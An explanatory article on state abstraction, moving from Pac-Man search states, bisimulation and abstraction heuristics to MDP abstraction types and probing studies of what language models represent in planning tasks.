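# State abstraction in search and in neural networks: which internal distinctions can be discarded without changing behaviour

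## What a search state leaves out

State abstraction means treating different situations as the same when their differences don't matter to the problem. Computer scientists use it to make planning practical, since a program searching for a sequence of moves has far fewer cases to work through if it can leave out most facts about the world. A similar idea appears in research on neural networks, where people claim that a trained model "ignores" some difference between two inputs. The search case is older and easier to state exactly.

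A common teaching example is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a character moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. Klein and Abbeel's *Search*, lecture slides for the introductory AI course at the University of California, Berkeley, counts the possible situations in one small maze. Pac-Man can stand on any of 120 squares and face in any of 4 directions. Each of the two ghosts can be on any of 12 squares, and each of the 30 pellets is either present or gone. That makes 120 × 4 × 12² × 2³⁰ combinations, which is over 74 trillion according to Stone and Zhu's version of the slides for the University of Texas at Austin, also titled *Search*.

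A program that only has to find a path from one square to another in Pac-Man can ignore everything except Pac-Man's position, so it has 120 possible states. A program that has to eat every pellet must also track which of the 30 pellets remain, which raises the number of states to 120 × 2³⁰, or about 129 billion.

### The parts of a search problem

A search problem starts with a *state space*, the set of all states the program may have to consider. An *action* is a move available in a state, such as a step north, south, east or west in the maze. The state that results from an action is its *successor*, and each action can have a *cost*, such as 1 per step. A *goal test* is a function that returns true for states that count as success. A solution is any sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state that passes the goal test, and an optimal solution is one with the lowest total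 cost.

Klein and Abbeel distinguish two senses of "state". The *world state* includes every detail of the environment, while a *search state* keeps only the details needed for planning. In the path problem, an action updates only the location, and the goal test compares the location with the target. In the pellet problem, an action updates the location and possibly one pellet's true-or-false entry, and the goal test checks that all those entries are false.

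According to *State Spaces*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, a state contains whatever is necessary to predict the effects of an action and to determine whether the goal holds. In one of the textbook's examples, a player burns a unit of fuel at each step and must reach a certain square holding four coins, with any amount of fuel left over. Fuel is irrelevant to the goal test, but the state must include it because a player without fuel cannot move. In another example, the state of a delivery robot records where the robot and its parcels are, but omits the battery level and the colour of the floor. Omitting a detail assumes that it is irrelevant to the problem, and this assumption can be false. The battery level, for instance, matters if the robot could run out of charge before it finishes its deliveries.

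The right search state therefore depends on the problem as well as on the world. Klein and Abbeel set their students a variant in which Pac-Man must eat all the pellets while keeping the ghosts permanently scared, which he does by eating power pellets. The state must then include which power pellets remain and how much longer the ghosts will stay scared. The count of 74 trillion world states leaves out both, so even that "world state" is a simplified model of the game.

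A smaller state saves work during the search. Many plans lead to the same place, and a standard method, graph search, keeps a set of the states it has already expanded and skips any that come up again. Suppose one plan brings Pac-Man to a junction from the west, facing east, and another brings him there from the north, facing south. If the state includes facing direction, these are two states, and the program works out the moves from that junction twice. It may do so up to four times for every square in the maze. Including a running count of moves would be worse, because plans of different lengths could never reach the same state, and the program would search the same corridors over and over.

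Including too much detail in a search state is a recognised beginner's mistake. UT Austin's *Project 1*, a programming assignment that originated at Berkeley, requires students to find the shortest path that touches all four corners of a maze. The instructions forbid them to use the complete game state as the search state, on the grounds that the code will be "very, very slow" and "also wrong". The slowness follows from the counts above. The error probably arises because a corner counts as touched whether or not it held food, and the game state doesn't record a visit to an empty corner. A suitable state has Pac-Man's position and four true-or-false entries, one per corner, which gives 16 states per square. A complete description of the world must include such history wherever the problem depends on it.

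### Equivalence classes and quotients

Mathematicians describe this kind of merger with an *equivalence relation*, which meets three conditions: every state is related to itself; if A is related to B, then B is related to A; and if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C. "Agrees in everything except possibly facing direction" meets all three. "Is at most one square away from" fails the third, because the first and third squares of a corridor are each one square from the second but two squares from each other.

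An *equivalence class* is the set of all states related to a given state. Under the facing-direction relation, each class contains four states that differ only in the direction Pac-Man faces. Every state belongs to exactly one class. Replacing each class with a single state gives the *quotient*, which here has a quarter as many states as the original.

Any choice of search state defines an equivalence relation in the same way. Let φ map each world state s to its search state φ(s). Two world states A and B are equivalent exactly when φ(A) = φ(B). For the maze, the choices compare as follows.

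| Details kept | Number of states | World states merged into each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the count | about 74.2 trillion | 1 |
| Everything except facing direction | about 18.6 trillion | 4 |
| Position and pellets | about 129 billion | 576 |
| Position only | 120 | about 618 billion |

A quotient need not be useful. A programmer could put all 120 squares into one class, and the result would be a valid quotient in which no path problem makes sense. Dropping the facing direction works because turning has zero cost and never changes where Pac-Man can go next. In general, merging states is safe only if the merger meets conditions on actions, costs and goals.

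### The internal states of a neural network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets so that the outputs fit a set of examples. The network computes in *layers*, each of which takes in lists of numbers and passes new lists to the next layer. An *activation* is the list that the network computes at one layer. A list of, say, 4,096 numbers can also be treated as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

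Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and compute an activation for every token position at every layer. The model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) is a typical recent size, with 48 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers, and a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. If a computer stores each number in 16 bits, a common precision, a single activation has 2 to the power 65,536 possible bit patterns. That figure has nearly 20,000 digits, compared with 14 for the maze's 74 trillion.

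Nearly all such models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds to a running total and does not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the *residual stream*. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one position as a sum:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

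In these models, the attention update brings in information from the streams at earlier positions, while the feed-forward update depends only on the position's own stream. The activation at one position is therefore only part of what the network carries forward, because later tokens can also draw on all the positions before it.

Some recent models use hyper-connections, which Sebastian Raschka describes as widening the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixing them from layer to layer. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lists a version on the model card for its V4 model. In such a network, the state at one layer and position consists of all the parallel streams.

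A programmer can delete the variable for facing direction from a Pac-Man state because the variable has a name and a place in the code. The entries of an activation in a network's residual stream have no such labels. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. If the activations distinguish left from right, the distinction may lie along any direction in the space, spread over thousands of entries.

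Information that a layer adds to the residual stream also stays there unless a later layer removes it, even if no later layer uses it. Two activations can therefore differ in ways that don't affect what the model goes on to produce.

### Outputs as probabilities, and the distance between them

After the last layer, the model converts the final residual stream into one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The output is a *probability distribution* over the next token. For Solar Open 2, this is a list of 196,608 positive numbers that add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

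A search returns a plan, and two plans are either the same or not. Two distributions can differ by any amount, so researchers need a measure of how much. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every token x and ln is the natural logarithm. Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under P.

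Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "left", "right" and "stop". P gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Q gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The contributions to the KL divergence are 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.108 for "left", 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ −0.081 for "right", and 0 for "stop", where the distributions agree. The total is about 0.027. If Q instead swapped P's probabilities for "left" and "stop", giving 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence would be about 1.17.

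The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. With the original Q, D(P ‖ Q) is about 0.027 and D(Q ‖ P) is about 0.029, so a reported figure means little unless the order is known. The divergence can also be positive when the generated text is the same. Both P and the original Q make "left" the most probable token, so a program that always picks the most probable token would produce the same word from either.

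KL divergence is often used because of that sensitivity. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) replaced activations in one run of a language model with activations from another, and measured the effect of each replacement by the KL divergence between the original and altered output distributions. This measure requires no correct answer. Counting right and wrong answers would have been unreliable, because the model passed a check of its factual knowledge on only 65 of 21,919 test prompts. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses KL divergence in the same kind of experiment. It divides the altered prediction's divergence from the original prediction by its divergence from the prediction of the run that supplied the activation. A ratio above 1 means that the altered prediction is closer to the supplying run's prediction than to the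 original.

### Ignoring a difference

A path search ignores the facing direction in an exact sense. World states that differ only in facing direction have the same search state, so the program returns the same plan for all of them, and that plan is correct for each. The programmer merged these states deliberately, and anyone can find the merger in the code.

Nobody writes such a merger into a language model. We might still say that the network ignores the difference between two inputs if either one's activation could replace the other's without changing the output of the later layers, whatever text came next. This definition allows the activations themselves to differ, as they almost always do, at least slightly, when the inputs differ. It is closer to the search case, but it applies to points in a continuous space whose dimensions have no names, and to outputs that can differ by small or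 large amounts. It is therefore unclear whether ignoring a difference can mean the same thing for a network as it does for a search that may ignore which way Pac-Man is facing.

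## When a detail can be dropped from a search problem

Two states of a search problem are interchangeable if every plan that works from one also works from the other, at the same cost. Nobody can check this by comparing all the plans, because a maze with a single loop already has infinitely many. It is enough to check what happens at each step. An equivalence relation gives a safe merger if any two equivalent states A and B meet three conditions:

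- Either both are goal states or neither is.
- The same actions are available in both, and each action has the same cost in both.
- Each action leads from A and from B to states that are again equivalent.

Computer scientists call such a relation a *bisimulation*. *Computing Perfect Heuristics in Polynomial Time*, by Nissim, Hoffmann and Helmert, uses this definition for planning problems but leaves out costs, because every action in its problems costs the same. The condition on where actions lead refers to the relation being defined. This is not circular, because a programmer first proposes a grouping of the states and then checks whether it meets the conditions.

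Grouping Pac-Man's states by square passes this check for the path problem. The goal test and the available moves depend only on the square, every move costs 1, and a step east leads to the same neighbouring square whichever way Pac-Man was facing.

*State Spaces* uses a tutoring program as an example of how a grouping can fail. The program's states record which topics a student knows, and its actions are lessons. If the result of a lesson also depends on aptitude, the same lesson can take two students with the same knowledge to different states, so the state has to include aptitude.

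### From single steps to whole plans

If A and B are equivalent, any sequence of n actions that is possible from A is also possible from B, has the same cost from both, and leads to equivalent final states. The proof is by induction on n, starting from n = 0.

With no actions, the cost is 0 and the final states are A and B themselves, which are equivalent. Now take a sequence of n + 1 actions. By assumption, the first n work from B as well as from A, cost the same, and lead to equivalent states A′ and B′. The last action is available in A′, so it is also available in B′ at the same cost, and the resulting states are equivalent. The total costs are therefore equal, so the claim holds for n + 1.

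Equivalent states either both pass the goal test or both fail it, so an action sequence that reaches the goal from A also reaches it from B, and vice versa. The two states therefore have the same plans at the same costs, and so the same optimal plans.

A program that uses the merger searches for a plan among classes of states. In this quotient, an action leads from class C to class D if it does so for at least one state in C. Nissim and colleagues show that under a bisimulation, any plan found in the quotient also works in the original problem. Suppose the plan starts with an action from C to D. The program's actual starting state is equivalent to a state in C that the action takes to D, so the action takes the starting state to D too. The same reasoning covers every later step. The last class contains a goal state, and equivalent states are either all goals or all non-goals, so the state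 that the program actually reaches is a goal.

The definition extends to problems in which actions have uncertain results and earn rewards. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) states the conditions for every action a and every class C as

r(A, a) = r(B, a) and Σ P(u | A, a) = Σ P(u | B, a),

where r is the immediate reward, P(u | A, a) is the probability that action a leads from A to u, and both sums run over the states u in C. Only the total probability of each class has to match. Suppose a step east on a slippery floor succeeds nine times in ten. From A, Pac-Man ends up facing north with probability 0.6 and south with probability 0.3, while from B these figures are reversed. If the merger ignores facing, both totals are 0.9 and the difference doesn't matter. The paper traces the idea to work by Kemeny and Snell in 1960 on when the states of a random process can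 be lumped together. The equalities are exact, although approximate versions of bisimulation exist.

### Finding the coarsest safe merger

Many groupings meet the conditions. Leaving every state in a class of its own is one of them, and it saves nothing. Among all the bisimulations of a problem there is always a coarsest one, which merges every pair of states that any of the others merges. A procedure called *partition refinement* finds it:

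1. Put all the goal states in one class and all the other states in another.
2. Look for a class whose members differ in their available actions or costs, or from which the same action leads to different classes.
3. Split that class so that members that differ in this way are separated.
4. Repeat until no class needs splitting.

The procedure must stop, because each split adds a class and there can never be more classes than states. When it stops, the grouping meets all three conditions, since any violation would have caused another split. The procedure also never separates two bisimilar states. They start in the same class, and the first split to separate such a pair would need an action that takes them to different classes. But their successors are bisimilar too, so they would still be in the same class at that point.

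Groote, Martens and de Vink (2022), in *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement*, compare how fast partition refinement algorithms can run on a problem with n states and m transitions, where a transition is one action taken from one state. An early algorithm by Kanellakis and Smolka takes time proportional to m × n in the worst case. Paige and Tarjan reduced this to m × log n by leaving the largest part of a split class in place and moving only the smaller parts. Hopcroft had earlier used this technique to simplify finite automata, for which the Myhill–Nerode theorem describes the resulting classes. Groote and colleagues proved that no partition refinement algorithm can run faster than (m + n) × log n in general, apart from constant factors.

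These algorithms need a list of all the states, so they cannot be run directly on Pac-Man's 74 trillion. A programmer who drops the facing direction checks the three conditions by reasoning from the rules of the game instead.

The result also depends on the initial classes. Groote and colleagues note that if all states start in one class, and every action is available in every state and has a single result, that class never splits. Without a goal test to tell states apart, differences in where the actions lead don't affect the result.

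### A corridor with three cells

An agent stands in a corridor of three cells, numbered from left to right, and faces left or right. There are six world states: 1L, 1R, 2L, 2R, 3L and 3R. The agent has to reach cell 3, facing either way, and the plan ends as soon as it gets there.

Suppose first that turning takes no separate action, as in Pac-Man. The actions are "go left" and "go right". Each has a step cost of 1, moves the agent one cell and leaves it facing the way it moved. Refinement starts with the goal class {3L, 3R} and the class {1L, 1R, 2L, 2R}. "Go right" leads from 2L and 2R to the goal class, but from 1L and 1R only to cell 2, so the larger class splits into {1L, 1R} and {2L, 2R}. No further splits occur, which leaves one class per cell, so the direction the agent faces can be dropped from the state.

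Now suppose that the actions are "forward" and "turn around", and that each takes one step. The initial classes are the same, but "forward" now has different results among the non-goal states. It leads from 2R to the goal, from 1R to 2R and from 2L to 1L, and it is not available in 1L, where the agent faces a wall. The non-goal class therefore splits into {2R}, {1R, 2L} and {1L}. At the next pass, "forward" leads from 1R to {2R} and from 2L to {1L}, so 1R and 2L separate as well. Refinement stops with five classes, and only 3L and 3R remain merged.

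Even that merger depends on the plan ending at the goal. If the agent could carry on, it could move forward from 3L but not from 3R, and all six states would be distinct.

The five classes preserve the exact sequence of actions, which is more than some programs need. 1R and 2L are both two steps from the goal, one by "forward, forward" and the other by "turn around, forward". From either state, one action leads to 2R and the other to 1L. If the names of the actions don't matter, 1R and 2L can be merged, leaving four classes. Nissim and colleagues use this kind of merger, which preserves each state's distance to the goal but not the plans. Other mergers preserve even less, such as only each state's value or only its best action.

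| What the merger preserves | Turning | Classes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the goal is reachable | free or one step | all six states together | 1 |
| Plans and costs | free | {1L, 1R}, {2L, 2R}, {3L, 3R} | 3 |
| Costs, ignoring action names | one step | {1L}, {1R, 2L}, {2R}, {3L, 3R} | 4 |
| Plans and costs | one step | {1L}, {1R}, {2L}, {2R}, {3L, 3R} | 5 |

Ignoring the names of actions can save far more in larger problems. *Merge-and-Shrink Abstraction* (Helmert, Haslum and colleagues, 2014) describes a problem that amounts to a row of n switches, all initially off, with a separate action to turn on each one. Any two states differ in which switches are still off, and therefore in which actions are available, so a strict bisimulation merges nothing. With ten switches it has 1,024 classes, but if action names are ignored, states with the same number of switches on can be merged,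 leaving 11 classes.

If the only question is whether a plan exists, all six corridor states can go into one class, because the agent can reach cell 3 from each of them. This merger breaks the condition on goals, since it groups goal states with non-goal states. A program that used it could report that a plan exists, but it could not find one or recognise when the agent had arrived.

The usual reason for dropping Pac-Man's facing direction is that turning takes no steps, but whether it can be dropped also depends on what the program has to find. If each turn took a step, the number of classes of equivalent states would rise from three to five when plans matter, but would stay at one when only reachability matters. A program that only has to determine whether there is a way out of the maze can therefore ignore facing, and much else, even if turning is slow.

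Facing still matters to plans even when turning is free. If "turn around" were a separate action with a cost of 0, facing would no longer affect the cost of reaching the goal, but "forward" would still take the agent from 2L and 2R to different cells, so refinement would again end with five classes. Facing becomes irrelevant to plans only when each action specifies a direction of travel and includes any turn it requires. *Exercise 3.3* in Russell and Norvig's AI textbook covers this change. The maze robot at first has to turn and then move forward. In a later version, its only action is to travel in any of the four directions until it reaches a turning point, so its orientation no longer needs to be in the state.

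### A vehicle that cannot turn freely

In an exercise from Berkeley's AI course, the search state has to include the direction a vehicle faces. The version in *Discussion 01* describes a car-like vehicle in a maze of M by N squares. It faces north, south, east or west and has a speed between 0 and a maximum, Vmax. The "fast" action raises the speed by 1 and "slow" lowers it by 1, and the vehicle then moves forward by as many squares as its new speed. It can turn left or right only when its speed is 0, and actions that would hit a wall are illegal. The goal is to stop on the exit square in as few actions as possible.

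Take two stationary vehicles on the same square, one facing east and the other north. "Fast" moves them to different squares, so the states fail the condition on where actions lead. Speed has to stay as well, because a stationary vehicle can turn and a moving one cannot. The state therefore consists of a direction, a position and a speed, which gives

4 × M × N × (Vmax + 1) = 4MN(Vmax + 1)

states, where the 1 accounts for a speed of 0. A maze of 10 by 10 squares with a maximum speed of 3 has 1,600 states, compared with 100 if position were enough. The larger state space doesn't mean more choices at each step. According to the solutions in *CS188 Spring 2014 Section 0* (2014), the vehicle never has more than three actions available, and it has three only when it is stationary.

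The direction the vehicle faces can even affect whether it can reach the exit. Suppose it is travelling at speed 3 with one free square between it and a wall. It has no legal action, because "slow" would move it two squares, "fast" would move it four, and it is moving too quickly to turn. If it were on the same square at the same speed but facing a long open corridor, it could slow down, stop and turn. Even a program that only checks whether the exit is reachable must therefore keep track of direction in this problem.

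The formula doesn't give the smallest possible number of states. The exit counts as reached whichever way the vehicle faces, so the four stationary states on the exit square can be merged, as 3L and 3R were in the corridor.

### Mergers that add false paths

Planning programs often merge more states than a bisimulation allows. Helmert and colleagues report that small bisimulations hardly ever exist in practice, even for simple problems. Merging more states keeps every real path, because any action that leads from one state to another also leads from the first state's class to the second's. But it can also create false paths, which reach one member of a class and continue with an action that is possible only from another member.

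In the corridor where turning takes a step, grouping the states by cell creates false paths of this kind. The agent can move forward from 1R to cell 2 and from 2R to cell 3, so the quotient has a two-step plan from cell 1 to the goal. That plan fails immediately from 1L, because the agent is facing the wall, and reaching the goal from there actually takes three steps.

The lowest cost of reaching the goal from a state can be too low in the quotient but never too high, because replacing each state along a lowest-cost real plan with its class gives a path to the goal in the quotient with the same cost.

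That makes coarse mergers useful as *heuristics*, which are estimates of the remaining cost that guide a search. The standard algorithm A* expands states in order of the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is *admissible*, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first plan A* returns is optimal. A program can compute all the distances in a small quotient beforehand, store them in a table and look them up while it searches the original problem. According to *A General Theory of Additive State Space Abstractions* (2011), the use of abstractions to create heuristics began in the late 1970s.

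Helmert and colleagues illustrate the loss of accuracy with a truck that has to move two packages from a location on the left to one on the right. The truck starts on the right, and the shortest plan has six actions: drive left, load both packages, drive back and unload both. If the search state keeps only the position of one package, the estimate is 2 actions, because loading and unloading that package appears to be enough. Keeping the truck's position as well raises the estimate to 4. With ten packages, the same two variables would still give an estimate of 4, although the shortest plan would have 22 actions.

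The vehicle exercise includes a similar estimate, the distance to the exit divided by the maximum speed, Vmax. It is admissible because a vehicle with no walls in its way, free turning and unlimited acceleration could cover the whole distance at Vmax. If a stationary vehicle faces an exit nine squares away and Vmax is 3, the estimate is 3 actions. The vehicle actually needs 6, moving 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 squares. The distance itself, 9, would be an overestimate.

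An admissible heuristic can give a finite estimate even when the goal is unreachable. Suppose the agent in the corridor cannot turn. From 1L it cannot move, and from 2L it can only move to 1L. Grouping the states by cell still produces a path from cell 1 to cell 3, because the right-facing states can make those moves. The estimated cost from 1L is therefore 2, which is admissible because the true cost is infinite.

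*Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction*, by Bäckström and Jonsson, proves that admissibility guarantees that an abstraction is complete, but not that it is sound. An abstraction is *complete* if every real path has a counterpart among the merged states, and *sound* if every path among the merged states has a real counterpart. The paper's counterexample has three states with no moves between them, and an abstract version with moves from the first state to the second and from the second to the third. The real distance between any two of the states is infinite, so no estimate can exceed it and the heuristic is admissible, but neither abstract move exists in the original problem.

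To establish reachability, a merger needs a further property that Bäckström and Jonsson also define. Whenever a path in the quotient leads from the class of a state s to another class, a real path must lead from s itself to some member of that class. Grouping the corridor states by cell has this property exactly when the agent can turn, even at a cost.

Even a coarse merger can show that a goal is unreachable. Every real path also appears in the quotient, so if no path there leads to the goal, no real path does either. Engineers use this in model checking to verify that a system can never reach an error state. If the quotient does contain a path to an error, that path may not exist in the real system. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues call such paths "spurious" in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* and use them to decide which classes to split.

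Planners have adopted the same method. They start with all states in one class, find an optimal plan in the quotient and try to carry it out in the original problem. Pozo, Torralba and Linares López (2026), in *New Flaw Search Strategies in CEGAR for Cartesian Abstractions*, work through an example with the same truck and packages. Their quotient ignores the truck's position and, once one package has arrived, no longer distinguishes whether the other is in the truck or at its destination. The optimal plan in this quotient loads both packages and unloads one. It fails at the first action because the truck is on the right and the packages are on the left, so the planner splits the first class by the truck's position. If the planner worked backwards from the goal, it would find a different fault, that the second package never leaves the truck, and would make a different split. Pozo and colleagues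 found that the choice of fault strongly affects how accurate the resulting heuristic is. If the quotient's optimal plan works in the original problem, the planner can stop, because the plan is optimal there too.

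## Which behaviour the grouping has to keep

A bisimulation preserves every plan and its cost, which is more than many programs need. A program that only has to pick its next move can ignore any difference that doesn't change which move is best. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, have ranked groupings of states by how much behaviour each one preserves.

They usually describe a problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Taking action a in state s earns an immediate *reward* R(s, a) and leads to state u with probability P(u | s, a). A step that costs 1 has a reward of −1. A *policy* π assigns an action to every state. The *value* of an action, Qπ(s, a), is the total reward a program can expect if it takes a in s and then follows π. The optimal policy π* earns the most from every state, and the values of actions under it satisfy

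Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(u | s, a) · max Q*(u, b),

where the sum runs over the next states u and the maximum over the actions b available in u. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

In the corridor where turning takes a step, with γ = 1, Q*(1R, forward) is −2 because the goal is two steps away. Q*(1R, turn around) is −4 because the agent then has to turn back before walking to the goal.

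### Five groupings

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier proposals into five types. Each type sets a condition that any two states A and B in the same class must meet.

The strictest type preserves the problem's model, meaning its rewards and transitions. It has the same conditions as a bisimulation. For every action, A and B must earn the same reward and have the same total probability of leading to each class. A program using this grouping can still predict the reward and the next class after any action.

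A weaker condition preserves only values, for every action a and every policy π that acts alike in merged states:

Qπ(A, a) = Qπ(B, a).

Suppose every action in A leads to a prize of 5, while every action in B leads to a coin toss for 0 or 10. Every action in both states has an expected value of 5, so A and B can share a class. From the class alone, the program can still predict its average prize, but not whether that prize is certain or depends on a coin toss.

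Weaker still is to preserve values under optimal play only, so that for every action a

Q*(A, a) = Q*(B, a).

Suppose A leads to room X and B to room Y. Each room has two levers, and pulling either ends the game. The left lever gives a reward of 5 in both rooms, while the right lever gives 0 in X and 3 in Y. Under optimal play, A and B both have a value of 5 and can merge. But a policy of always pulling right would get 0 from A and 3 from B, and the grouping loses this difference. Estimating the value of another policy therefore requires different conditions for merging, and *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces a set of them.

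Rooms X and Y cannot merge under this condition, because their right levers pay different amounts. They can merge if the grouping has to preserve only the best action and its value. In that case some action a* must be best in both states, with

Q*(A, a*) = Q*(B, a*).

The program then no longer knows how much a mistake would cost.

The coarsest type preserves the best action alone. Some action a* must satisfy

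Q*(A, a*) ≥ Q*(A, b) and Q*(B, a*) ≥ Q*(B, b)

for every action b. A room where the left lever pays 50 and the right lever pays nothing could now join X and Y, and the program wouldn't know whether it was about to win 5 or 50.

This last grouping can drop details that seem essential, such as the agent's position. In the corridor where turning takes a step, the best action is "forward" in 1R and 2R and "turn around" in 1L and 2L, so it depends only on the direction the agent faces. If the grouping must also preserve values, it has to keep position, because the goal is two steps from 1R and only one from 2R.

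Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compare three of the groupings in a grid world whose state consists of X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action advances the colour and incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. A grouping that preserves Q* must keep the colour and both coordinates. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour, and one that preserves only the best action needs just the X coordinate.

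### Why the best action is not enough for planning

The coarsest grouping can express an optimal policy, but a program may be unable to find that policy by planning with the merged states. To plan with them, it must assign rewards and transitions to each class. If the states in a class differ in these, the program must take a weighted average. Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022), in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that fixed weights do not depend on how the program reached the class, and that the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large.

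Averaging is safe when the grouping preserves Q*, because the averaged values are equal. It is also safe when the grouping preserves the best action and its value. That action is then worth the same in every state in a class, and no other action is worth more in any of them, so no other action can have a higher average. But if the grouping preserves only the best action, a class can contain states of very different value, and the program will misjudge the actions that lead to that class.

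Jong and Stone (2005) give a two-step example in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. At the first step, action a gives a reward of 0 and leads to a good state, while action b gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor one. In the good state, both actions give a reward of 3. In the poor state, a gives 0 and b gives 1. Starting with a therefore earns the best total, 3, while starting with b earns at most 2.

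Since b is a best action in both the good state and the poor one, the coarsest grouping allows them to merge. This hides the only reason to choose a first, which is that it leads to the good state. Both first moves now lead to the same class, and b gives 1 more reward immediately, so the program starts with b and ends up with a total of 2.

The same problem affects programs that learn by trial and error. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimated value for each action in each class. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next class. According to Walsh and colleagues, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the grouping preserves the model, the values under every policy or the values under optimal play. If the grouping preserves only the best action and its value, the estimates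 may never settle. In the lever rooms, for example, the estimate for the right lever would depend on how often the program visited X and Y. The action with the highest estimate is still optimal. With the coarsest grouping, Q-learning can settle on the wrong policy.

Whether a detail matters can also change during a task. Jong and Stone use a taxi problem with 500 states, in which the passenger's destination has no effect on the best action until the passenger is in the taxi. They place each partial grouping like this inside an optional multi-step action, so that if the grouping is harmful in some state, the program can learn not to choose that action there.

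### What language models keep in a planning task

Lyle (2022) notes in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that a neural network's internal features can also be interpreted as a state abstraction, and the remaining layers as a function that estimates values from it. We can then ask which of these groupings a trained network's features resemble.

*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) examines this question in language models. It uses a text task called REPLACE, in which a model has to move objects between containers until the contents match a description. The model can move one step, pick up an object or put one down. In one example, the model is at the second of five containers, which holds a creature and a letter. The model must remove the letter, remove a key from the first container, and move a beer from the third to the fourth. The best next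 action is to pick up the letter.

The full world state consists of the containers' names, their present and desired contents, the agent's location, and what it is holding and should be holding at the end. The researchers worked out what each grouping needs:

- To preserve the model, a state can omit only the containers' names.
- To preserve Q*, it needs the agent's location, what it is holding, the contents of the container beside it, the relative positions of the containers it still has to visit, and the next object to handle.
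- To preserve the best action, it needs only the next object and where that object is relative to the agent: to the left, to the right, in the container beside it or in its hands.

The models included Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. Most failed at the task when given only instructions and two worked examples. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned models (trained them further) on 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of Llama 2 13B from 3% to 88% on a version with containers in a row, and from 2% to 85% on a version with rooms in a grid.

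The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's activations. They used the activation from which the model predicts its next action, and rescaled the scores so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect. The results for Llama 2 13B were as follows.

| Fact | Coarsest grouping that needs it | Containers, prompted only | Containers, fine-tuned | Rooms, fine-tuned |
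|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of containers | none | 21.1 | 18.0 | 12.2 |
| Present contents of all containers | model | 3.5 | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| Desired contents of all containers | model | 11.1 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Agent's location | Q* | 16.8 | 97.5 | 99.1 |
| Objects the agent is holding | Q* | 32.0 | 29.2 | 37.3 |
| Contents of the container beside it | Q* | 44.0 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| Containers still to visit | Q* | 0.0 | 58.7 | 54.5 |
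| Next object to handle | best action | 11.6 | 79.6 | 74.5 |
| Where that object is | best action | 17.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved recovery of most goal-related facts but barely changed that of the wider world state. The other fine-tuned models showed the same pattern. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that models that do well at the task keep goal-oriented distinctions and mostly discard the information needed to predict how the world will change.

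Two further experiments support this. Colour was irrelevant in the original task, and a probe could not tell whether a nearby object lacked a given colour. The researchers then added a painting action and made colour part of the goal, and after fine-tuning on this new task, the score for that fact rose from 0 to 37.7. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on action sequences that included random legal moves, which might have encouraged it to represent the world more fully. Instead, the average score for the facts needed to preserve the model fell slightly, from 30.6 to 27.4.

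The results match the theory only partly. What the agent is holding affects the value of its actions, yet the scores for that fact stayed at around 30. Containers' names are irrelevant to the task, but probes could still recover them better than chance, with a score of about 40 for the prompted Phi3-17b, the largest model tested.

The "discarded" information was still present elsewhere in the network. Probing the activations at the words for each object recovered the objects' present locations with a score of 95.7. In a transformer, later positions can draw on those activations through attention. The finding therefore concerns what the model gathers at the point where it picks an action, and the network as a whole may still have access to much more. The paper also acknowledges that a probe cannot establish whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

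### The Othello board

The REPLACE results allow another interpretation of a well-known experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. According to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, it was nearly perfect at predicting legal moves after training on 20 million sequences. Probes could recover the board state from its activations, and the researchers suggested that the network had developed an "emergent world model".

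Li, Cao and Cheung argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. They say that most of the board can be worked out from the set of legal moves. A network that kept only what it needed to predict those moves would therefore keep nearly the whole board, so a probe would find the board whether or not the network had learned a general model of the game. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need a task like REPLACE, in which the groupings require different facts.

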